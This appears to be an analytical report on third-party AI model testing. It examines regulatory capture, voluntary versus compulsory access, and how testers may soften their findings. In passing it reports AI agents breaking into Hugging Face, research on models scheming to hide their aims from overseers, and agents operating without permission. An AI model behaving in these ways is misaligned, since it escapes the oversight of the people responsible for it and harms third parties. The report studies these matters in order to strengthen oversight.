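# Does compulsory AI testing make testers more independent than voluntary access deals?

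## Who tests AI models, on what terms, and what capture means

Third-party testing is the examination of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that built it. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), run their own safety tests, and for years outsiders had to trust the results. Since 2023, governments and private groups have set up their own teams of testers. They check whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts in ways its overseers cannot control, and whether its safeguards hold. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the public can use the model.

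Most of this testing depends on the developer's consent. A tester that needs a developer's permission may hesitate to offend it, so some legislators and research groups want a law requiring developers to submit to testing. The opposite worry is that such a law would give firms a reason to try to influence the rules and the people who write them.

### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, lists four subjects of study: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as the manipulation of beliefs, autonomous action with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. AISI tests models in tiers, starting with automated questions and tasks that take a few days to run. If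 the results look worrying, staff spend a week or two attacking the model by hand. If there is a serious jump in ability, experts probe the model for several weeks, sometimes with trials that compare people using the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

AISI has no legal power over any developer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) found that the institute still could not compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned about the pace of AI at the turn of December 2026, he was "offering" the companies the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's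 *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, but the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security. Its staff test models for abilities such as planning the synthesis of a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack, and developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards so that those abilities show. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. It cannot demand a model or delay a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 report, notes that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required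 to act on its findings. The same report puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that.

Private testers work alongside the two government bodies. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures how long and complicated a task can be before an AI agent needs help to finish it. An agent is a model that uses software tools and acts over many steps. Apollo Research, which started as a non-profit in London, looks for scheming, where a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people who oversee it. Neither group has legal power, and before release they can examine only what a developer shows them. In 2026 a committee of British MPs heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

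### Voluntary deals and legal duties

A voluntary access deal is an agreement under which a developer gives a tester access to its models and may withdraw without breaking a law. CAISI's arrangements are the clearest example. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the arrangements cover government evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and related research. The Next Web describes them as commitments that a company can drop at any time, not contracts. A developer that found something alarming in its own model could lawfully withhold the model from CAISI and still release it.

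Compulsory testing is testing that the law requires, and it comes in three grades, which British and American proposals from 2026 illustrate.

- **A duty to give access.** The developer must open the model to a tester who asks. In October the British government put forward a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill which, on the account of Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.
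- **A duty to hire an auditor.** The developer must have an outside examiner, usually a private one. The draft Great American AI Act would put CAISI in charge of licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. As Transformer reads the draft, developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.
- **A duty to complete a review before release.** Here the model stays off the market until somebody has examined it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report of the MPs' inquiry, lists gaps in pre-release safety evidence and in the power to stop a release. Its authors want a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment.

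The grades do not follow a simple order. A duty to give access may let a government's own experts examine the model but leave the release date entirely to the developer. A pre-release review can delay a product for months based on an examination by the developer's own contractor. Campaigners often ask for several grades at once. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, wants a regulator that can compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

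### What capture means

Critics of both arrangements fear capture. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Until then, the usual assumption was that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler argued in that article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He held that an industry with enough political strength will try to use the state's power to coerce, above all to keep new rivals out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

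Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, and a ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. His method is a bigger problem. He wanted to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, but nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone looking for winners will nearly always find them.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set out to repair this. In the introduction to their volume, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a steady or repeated turning of regulation, whether in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it, from the public's interest to the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture has three things to show:

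1. an account of the public interest definite enough that somebody could prove it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor the fact that firms benefited is enough to show capture, because drift, coincidence or an honest mistake can produce the same result. Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common.

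Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public gets less from a regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. For Stigler, capture meant more regulation, but firms can also weaken a rule until it costs them little, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

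Their first requirement is hard to meet in AI testing. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture shows up as a gap between what the law required and what the agency did. Testers under voluntary deals have no such statute. No act of Congress sets out CAISI's duties, and AISI's founding paper offers only a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It is hard to show that a body has strayed from a task nobody has written down, so a testing law would at least make capture easier to show.

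AISI and METR don't regulate anyone, so a definition of capture that covers testers has to be somewhat wider than one written for regulators. In this wider sense, capture means that a tester's or rule-writer's decisions consistently shift towards the interests of the firms it examines and away from the public's. It takes three forms.

Capture of the findings occurs when a tester states a finding more mildly, later or less completely than the evidence warrants. This can happen without any payment. Among the mechanisms that Carpenter and Moss collect is the regulator who would like to serve the public but backs off for fear of retaliation. Against a tester on a voluntary deal, a developer could most obviously retaliate by refusing access at the next model launch.

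Capture of the rules happens in the legislature, or in the agency that decides what a test must include. Firms might press for a testing requirement so expensive that only the largest can meet it, or so loose that it changes nothing. In either case, the testers may be honest and still run the wrong test.

Cultural capture affects the outlook of both testers and rule-writers. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American bank regulators gave the banks so much of what they wanted before the 2008 crash, apparently without bribes. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that people adopt a view more readily when it comes from someone they count as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large bank. An executive introduced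 himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied. The man worked for the bank's regulator, which kept a team on the premises.

The conditions for the kind of capture Kwak describes exist in AI testing. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and The Next Web notes that evaluators and developers come from the same pool of talent. AISI describes its role as partly that of a "constructive partner" to developers, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists strengthening safeguards with companies as one use of its findings. None of this is evidence of capture. Testers need people who understand the models, and most of those people have worked for the firms that make them. A tester that finds a weakness in a safeguard should also tell the people who can fix it.

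### Capture and its look-alikes

Suppose a tester reports that a new model gives little help to a would-be hacker, but a month after release hackers are using it successfully. Capture could explain the discrepancy, but so could at least three other things.

The tester may have honestly agreed with the developer, since the evidence before release was thin and a reasonable person could have read it either way. Kwak makes the same allowance for the bank regulators. He says that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, and that reasonable people could have disagreed at the time about much of the deregulation he deplores.

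The test may also have been poor. AISI acknowledges that automated tests have low accuracy on their own, and that nobody knows how fully any evaluation reveals what a model can do. A tester with two weeks and a small budget may miss what a patient attacker finds later.

The remaining possibility is political control, where ministers or officials have power over what a tester may examine or publish. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Such a restriction may suit a developer or anger it, but a remedy aimed at the firms would not remove it because the pressure comes from the tester's own government.

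A tester's findings are captured if they would have been different had the tester not depended on the firm. This test distinguishes capture from sincere belief, incompetence and political control. A tester who honestly believed its report, or who was incompetent, would have written the same report without that dependence, and one controlled by a minister would still have written whatever the minister allowed. The comparison has to hold access fixed, since a tester with no access would often have no finding at all. It should therefore be with the same tester, given the same access to the model but certain of getting access next time whatever it writes.

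This test is looser than the one Carpenter and Moss propose, because a tester can fail it without the firm having done anything. A tester who tones down a paragraph out of worry about next year's access fails it, even if the developer gave no hint. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that is not capture, because there was no intent or action by the industry. The difference matters to anyone who wants to accuse a company of wrongdoing, but not to a reader who only wants to know how far to trust the report.

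The test is harder to apply to cultural capture. If a tester shares the developer's assumptions because they trained together, a guarantee of future access changes nothing, and one would also have to imagine the tester without the same friendships and career. Kwak has never claimed to have solved this problem. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalled that the hard part of his original paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he granted that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Psychologists can separate such influences in a laboratory, but this is seldom practical in government.

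Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and the available comparisons are rough. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. Both testers need the developers' permission, so dependence on developers can hardly explain the difference, but a sixfold gap in funding may well explain it. The developers also wrote the documents and chose what to include.

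### Independence and the six controls

Capture concerns a tester's decisions, while independence concerns its position, so a tester can lack independence without being captured. A tester that depends on a firm for everything may still publish a damning report, at some risk to itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that evaluators must have the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and must be able to continue their work over time. An evaluator that publishes freely but relies on computing credits that a company can cancel does not meet their standard.

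Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from documents. The result also follows partly from the definition, since an evaluator whose supplier can withdraw the infrastructure at will already fails the continuity condition. Still, the distinction between designing a test and controlling the means to run it is useful, and it also applies to relations between testers and developers.

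For those relations it helps to split independence into six controls, each of which somebody must hold:

- **Access:** who decides whether the tester sees the model, and how much of it.
- **Choice of tester:** who picks the organisation that does the work.
- **Payment:** who funds it.
- **Scope and method:** who decides what to test for, how, and for how long.
- **Publication:** who decides what outsiders read, and when.
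- **Consequence:** who decides what follows a bad result.

A law can change one of these controls and leave the other five as they were. Suppose a statute requires only that every developer give an outside tester access before release. This takes away most of the developer's control over access, but perhaps not all of it, because the required depth of access may still be open to dispute. Sending a model questions, for example, is much more limited than studying its internal workings. The developer could also comply fully while choosing a friendly tester, paying it, deciding which tests it runs, withholding its report and releasing the model on schedule.

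Compulsion and independence do not always go together, as two hard cases show. In the first, a tester takes no money from the developer but needs its permission to test. AISI is in this position. Taxpayers fund it, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million in October 2026. In the second, the law requires an audit, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A licensing scheme like the one in the Great American AI Act could lead to this if its final text allowed it.

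| Control | AISI under a voluntary deal | Auditor required by law, hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer | The law, though the contract may settle the depth |
| Choice of tester | Developer, which may admit one tester and refuse another | Developer, perhaps from a licensed list |
| Payment | Taxpayer | Developer |
| Scope and method | AISI, within the access and time it gets | Auditor and developer, by contract |
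| Publication | AISI, subject to the terms of the deal | Auditor and developer, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Consequence | Developer | Developer, unless the law provides otherwise |

The developer can shut AISI out altogether. It cannot do that to auditors as a class, but it can replace any one of them, so an auditor has to worry that a reputation for severity could lose it the next contract. On payment and method, though, AISI is in the stronger position, even though it has no legal standing.

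American banking before 2008 had a similar arrangement. Supervision was compulsory, but Carpenter and Moss note that banks could adopt whichever legal form put them under the least rigorous regulator. One regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. Kwak writes that it seemed to court them as "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

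## Why a tester that needs permission may soften its findings

AISI takes no money from developers and writes its own tests, but it still needs a developer's permission to begin. According to the dependence argument, that need alone can influence what a tester publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assessors in general may soften their conclusions because their future access depends on cooperative relations with the company. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so some of them face this pressure themselves, although the paper says that a contributor need not endorse every claim. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about evaluators who depend on a developer for future work.

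The technology critic Meredith Whittaker made an earlier version of this argument in 2021, in an account of "structural capture" that Adan and colleagues adopt. She argues that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

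1. The tester will need the developer's models again.
2. The developer can withdraw that access, or make it worse, at little cost to itself.
3. A harsh finding makes the developer likelier to do so.
4. The tester cares more about keeping its access than about stating this particular finding in full.

A tester that needs the developer's permission has a reason to tone down a critical finding, even if the developer has made no threat and would have taken the criticism well.

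Testers need continued access because their findings go out of date. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting their models. A tester without further access can still use the product after its public release, and most outside assessment relies on public products and public information. But testing at that stage is too late to affect the release, and it seldom shows whether the developer softened or withheld its own bad results. The developer can also close customers' accounts, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. For similar reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators.

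It is less clear that a developer can withdraw access without harming itself. Withdrawal breaks no law, but the developer needs a credible tester. A favourable report helps the developer only if readers believe that the same tester would have published an unfavourable one, so throwing out a severe tester would make praise from the next one less credible. The developer would also lose help in finding weaknesses before they cause an incident, which Charnock and colleagues count among the benefits of letting outsiders in. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Either company would now have to break that promise to remove them.

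These consequences fall mainly on a developer that openly refuses access, but a developer can also restrict a tester quietly by allowing less time, supplying an earlier version of the model, or answering questions slowly. Few outsiders would notice, because, as Brundage and colleagues say, developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of developers limiting what evaluators could learn about a model and demanding results in a very short time. This doesn't prove retaliation, because a developer rushing to launch a model would put the same pressure on a tester it liked. Punitive restrictions are therefore hard to recognise, perhaps even for the tester.

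A developer can also appear open to scrutiny while choosing its own testers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A developer can do this without expelling anyone, by inviting the milder of two respected groups to test its next model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is METR and Redwood Research's report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In a comment under the forum version, one reader accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. One angry comment is poor evidence about OpenAI's motives. But most readers don't know the terms of a test, and a developer's need for credibility restrains it only when they do.

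Another objection is that a tester usually works with several developers, so it could lose one and still have others to test. CAISI, for example, has arrangements with at least five. But there are few companies at the frontier, and if the one that leaves has built the most dangerous model, the tester loses access to the model that most needs testing. The other developers also read the reports, and a critical one might please them because it embarrasses a rival, or make them worry that they will be criticized next.

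Government testers have a further protection, because the government can threaten to legislate if a company withdraws access. The clause that British ministers put forward in October 2026 makes that threat more believable. METR and Apollo have no such protection, so they presumably feel more pressure than AISI. But the threat works best against an open refusal. Ministers are unlikely to legislate over slow replies to emails, and passing a law takes far longer than launching a model. If the tester softens its report and keeps its access, the government has no withdrawal to respond to, and the public sees only a good working relationship.

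There is little direct evidence on whether harsh findings make AI developers less welcoming to testers, because their dealings are mostly confidential. There is some reason to doubt it, since a tester that finds a flaw in a safeguard before criminals do helps the developer. But the developer gets most of that benefit from hearing about the flaw in private. Publication adds embarrassment, and possibly legal trouble, without telling the developer anything new. Charnock and colleagues list the discovery of improprieties among developers' likely worries about hosting evaluators. Pressure is therefore likely to fall mostly on what the tester publishes and when, and a tester could be entirely frank in meetings and still soften its report.

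A conscientious tester can soften its findings in good faith. If toning down a paragraph about a small weakness will keep its access to the next model, which may be far more dangerous, softening looks like a service to the public. This reasoning fails if the tester softens every report, because access is useful only if the tester at some point uses it to publish something unwelcome.

### A small model of softening

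The trade-off fits into one inequality. The tester softens a finding when

p × V > C

Here p is the added chance of losing access if the tester publishes the finding in full rather than in softened form. V is the value of that access to the tester. C is the value of candour, meaning everything the tester would give up by softening the finding: the warning to the public, its professional pride, and its reputation if the truth came out later. V and C have to be in the same units.

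The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose V is 100 and a full report adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing access, so p is 0.10 and p × V is 10. The tester softens its report of a minor weakness, for which C is 5, because C is less than p × V. It publishes a middling finding, for which C is 15, and a grave one, for which C is 40, because C is greater than p × V in both cases.

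If the law requires the developer to admit the tester whatever the last report contained, the chance of losing access, p, might drop to 0.01. It probably wouldn't reach zero, since a developer can still fight the law in court or keep a product out of the country. But at 0.01, p × V is only 1, so the tester publishes all three findings in full.

The model also covers the objections to the dependence argument. A developer's need for a credible tester lowers p, as does a government's threat to legislate. Having other developers to test lowers V. The model cannot settle whether grave findings are safer from softening than minor ones, because C rises with the gravity of a finding but p may rise too. If publishing a report that could stop a launch added 50 percentage points to the chance of losing access, p × V would be 50 and the tester would soften even the grave finding.

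So far the model treats access as something a tester either has or lacks. In practice a developer that must open the door can still decide how helpful to be once the tester is inside. Let d be the added chance that a full report leaves the tester with access on worse terms, and L the value it loses when that happens. The tester now softens when

(p × V) + (d × L) > C

If L is 30 and d is 0.30 under a voluntary deal, the total pressure is 10 + 9, or 19, which is enough to soften both the minor and the middling finding. Under a bare legal right of access, some developers that would have thrown the tester out will make its work harder instead, so as p falls by 0.09, d might rise by the same amount, to 0.39. The pressure then falls to 1 + 11.7, or 12.7. The table adds a more detailed law, which sets the time, model versions and staff contact a tester must get and has somebody settle disputes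 quickly.

| Invented example | Voluntary deal | Bare right of access | Right of access with detailed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (added chance of losing access) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| d (added chance of worse terms) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Total pressure to soften | 19 | 12.7 | 4 |
| Minor finding (C = 5) | Softened | Softened | Published in full |
| Middling finding (C = 15) | Softened | Published in full | Published in full |
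| Grave finding (C = 40) | Published in full | Published in full | Published in full |

The boundaries would shift with different numbers, but a right of access alone will always leave the tester under some pressure to soften its findings, as long as it values help that the developer can limit.

### What a developer stops sharing under compulsion

Another objection to compulsion is that it may limit what even a fearless tester learns. A company under a legal duty may share only what the law lists, with lawyers answering the questions and engineers no longer volunteering information. On this view, a tester with legal powers is under less pressure to soften its findings, but it misses problems it did not know to ask about, which engineers would have mentioned to a voluntary tester.

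The objection has some force in AI, where much of what matters is hard to list in advance. A statute written two years before a test is unlikely to name the particular log file a tester turns out to need. Charnock and colleagues favour testers working on the developer's premises because they can pick up context, talk to staff directly and follow up unexpected findings.

Even a public auditor's mandate to request data is of little use unless someone is able and willing to provide it, as a case relayed by Kalkar and colleagues shows. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran an automated system built by an outside company, FAST Enterprises, and relied on that company to answer requests for data. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it credibly, completely and on time, which impeded later audits. The case doesn't show a firm punishing a harsh auditor,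 because the body under audit was a public agency that lacked control over its own records.

How much cooperation testers would lose under a law depends partly on how legislators write it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, with the developer giving reasons for any refusal. Unlike a fixed list, that standard expands as the company's own work does. Kalkar and colleagues would let a tester report that the evidence was insufficient and have that count as a proper result, so that a company couldn't get a better report by withholding material. Neither proposal can make engineers volunteer information, but a developer that already shares extra material because it wants help with its safeguards would still want that help under a law, and a minimum duty wouldn't stop it from sharing more.

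### Stock analysts and the managers they depend on

No study with a sample large enough for statistics has measured how AI developers treat testers after harsh reports. Accounting researchers have measured something similar among stock analysts, most of whom work for brokerage firms. Analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. They get much of their information from the managers of the companies they rate, and a manager can stop taking their calls.

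Financial analysts value access to company managers. In a survey of 365 analysts, *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* found that private communication with management was more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) still rank such access among an analyst's most highly valued services. Access may also affect how analysts speak to managers. *It's Showtime*, a study of analysts' careers, mentions their well-documented habit of congratulating managers on a "great quarter" during earnings calls. One writer it cites thinks analysts do this to improve their access, and another thinks they use the calls to audition for other jobs.

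Private favours are hard to observe, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for their effects. They reasoned that if managers give an analyst more information after a favourable recommendation, the analyst's earnings forecasts should become more accurate relative to those of other analysts. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Accuracy improved more for analysts with more favourable recommendations. A check on how often analysts issued forecasts independently of others supported this result.

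In the University of Washington's account of the study, *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto said managers can punish an analyst by barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments, not returning phone calls, and refusing to answer questions on conference calls. None of these requires a formal ban, and each has an obvious equivalent in a developer's dealings with a tester.

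In October 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) began prohibiting public companies from giving important inside information to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found that favourable analysts were more accurate than others before the rule, but found no statistical evidence of this advantage afterwards. This suggests that a law may weaken a firm's hold over the people who judge it.

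Chen and Matsumoto's data cover about seven years before the rule and only about twenty months after it, so they could have missed a smaller advantage that survived it. The later months also coincided with a long fall in share prices, which may have changed how managers and analysts behaved. The university's account of the study describes the rule as possibly "marginally effective", although Matsumoto says in it that the evidence suggests the rule discouraged managers from using some of their exclusionary tactics. The study also measured how managers responded, not whether analysts held back. Its result supports the premise that unfavourable judgments reduce analysts' access. From this, Matsumoto inferred that analysts who expect less information after a negative report could be less inclined to issue one.

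Regulation FD left managers free to choose which analysts may ask questions on quarterly earnings calls, which everyone can listen to. A public answer can still be worth more to the analyst who asked, because it may fill a gap in research that only that analyst has done. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, examined transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005, after the rule took effect. Analysts whose current recommendations were more favourable were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company also lost access on its calls compared with those who changed their recommendations in other ways.

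Mayew found that among analysts with favourable views of a company, the prestigious ones were more likely to get to ask a question on its earnings calls. Downgrading the company's stock reduced participation only for analysts without prestige. If AI developers behave similarly, their need for a credible tester will protect a tester whose absence outsiders would notice, such as AISI, but will do little for a small, new group. New testers would then learn caution while they are building their reputations.

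A transcript doesn't show who was waiting to speak, and analysts who like a company may be keener to ask questions. In a study of ethnic minority analysts on these calls, Flam and colleagues found evidence that both analysts' and managers' choices affected who took part. Mayew's pattern is therefore consistent with favouritism by managers, but favouritism may not explain all of it.

*Playing Favorites* later confirmed the pattern across a broad set of international markets. It describes a call in April 2007 on which Sealed Air let only a select few of the eleven analysts who covered it take part. Call, Sharp and Shohfi (2017), in *Implications of Buy-Side Analyst Participation in Public Earnings Conference Calls*, studied 81,000 transcripts from 3,300 companies between 2007 and 2016. They found that managers gave priority to analysts employed by investors, who asked questions on about 18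 per cent of calls, and discriminated against some other analysts.

Meetings with managers outside the calls also remained valuable to analysts after the rule. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied conferences at which brokers bring companies and investors together. When an analyst's firm had hosted a company, the analyst's changes of recommendation moved the share price more than those of other analysts, especially in the days after the conference. Hosts also produced more accurate and more timely earnings forecasts than other brokers. Hosting a conference is a different kind of favour from praising a company's shares, because it is a service to the company.

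Regulation FD thus appears to have removed, or at least reduced, the advantage that favourable analysts got from private information. In the terms of the model, the rule probably affected V more than p, because managers could still shut analysts out but had less private information to give those they favoured. The remaining pressure looks a lot like pressure over the quality of cooperation, which a bare right of access would also leave in place. A second reform complicates comparisons with later years. According to Chen and Palmon, the Global Settlement of 2003, an agreement between regulators and large investment banks, strengthened analysts' independence and curbed their conflicts of interest. Chen and Matsumoto's data end before the settlement. It falls in the middle of Mayew's period, and he still found favouritism.

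The parallel with AI testers is imperfect. Many analysts had a commercial reason to please companies besides access, because their employers also sold those companies banking services. AISI has nothing to sell, so the analyst studies may describe a stronger temptation than a government tester feels. The companies also had many analysts to choose from, while a developer that falls out with AISI will struggle to find another tester of the same standing.

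Other differences give AI testers more reason than analysts to soften their findings. V is larger because a tester without access before release has almost nothing to work with, whereas an analyst cut off by managers can still write a report from the accounts the law requires a company to publish. C is smaller because a softened finding about a model is less likely to damage the tester's reputation. It may go unnoticed for years, or forever if nobody exploits the weakness, whereas anyone can see that an analyst's forecast was wrong when the company announces its quarterly earnings. Nobody can repeat Chen and Matsumoto's study on AI testers, because there are too few to compare and no quarterly results to check their findings against.

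Regulation FD never gave analysts a right to meet with companies. A company could comply by telling everybody the same thing, even if that meant telling them less. A law on AI testing couldn't rely on equal disclosure, because the details of how a model might help someone build a weapon can't be made public. It would have to require developers to tell a few testers more than the public may know.

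## What the voluntary access deals of 2024 to 2026 show

The evidence on softening among AI testers comes from contracts, disputes and testers' own accounts of how they work. The most useful account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and disclosed a good deal about the terms on which OpenAI had given them access.

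### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit. OpenAI then invited them back for two more two-day visits, and they published on 26 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had publicly proposed the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Several of METR's other proposed questions were left out, including whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. A narrow scope may have been sensible, since three people could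 not have answered everything in two days, but the omitted questions mostly concerned OpenAI's conduct.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The complaint led to more access, which counts against the premise that criticism makes a developer less welcoming, but it was made privately, and answering it made OpenAI look open.

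OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

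The investigators write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this concern affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The footnote strongly suggests that some of the wording would have been different if testers had not needed permission, but it contains no such suggestion about the findings. The fear it describes is also wider than losing one's own access, so investigators with guaranteed access at OpenAI might still have worried about putting off other developers. An outsider can't tell how much changed, because the description would fit both a reordered paragraph and a dropped criticism.

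### METR's caution in other reports

In May, METR had written something similar about its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anybody's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR says its need for good working relationships still influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it.

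METR let any company leave silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and some supporting detail was removed without a note. It left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

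METR says the claims it omitted were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and a careful author with nothing to fear might also have cut them. The missing comparisons are harder to excuse, because a legislator or customer would want to know which of four companies had the weakest safeguards. METR lists its reluctance to say among the effects of its relationships, not among the limits of its data. This is probably the clearest case of a tester describing how the public went without information because the tester wanted to stay on good terms with developers.

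Formal contract terms are a poor guide to how much a developer's feedback changes a report. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve first. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Yet METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. Two months later, in the Hugging Face report, METR's staff did change the tone. That may be because the August subject was far more embarrassing. It is also possible that a veto influences what the tester puts in the first draft.

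A reader commenting on the May report concluded that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation, which was a fair description of the spring. By October, after a summer of incidents with runaway agents, developers badly needed evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, working in a quiet part of the industry until recently, whose support Anthropic and OpenAI were now seeking. The contracts of that autumn show how much the evaluators gained from this new bargaining power.

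### Who decides what outsiders read

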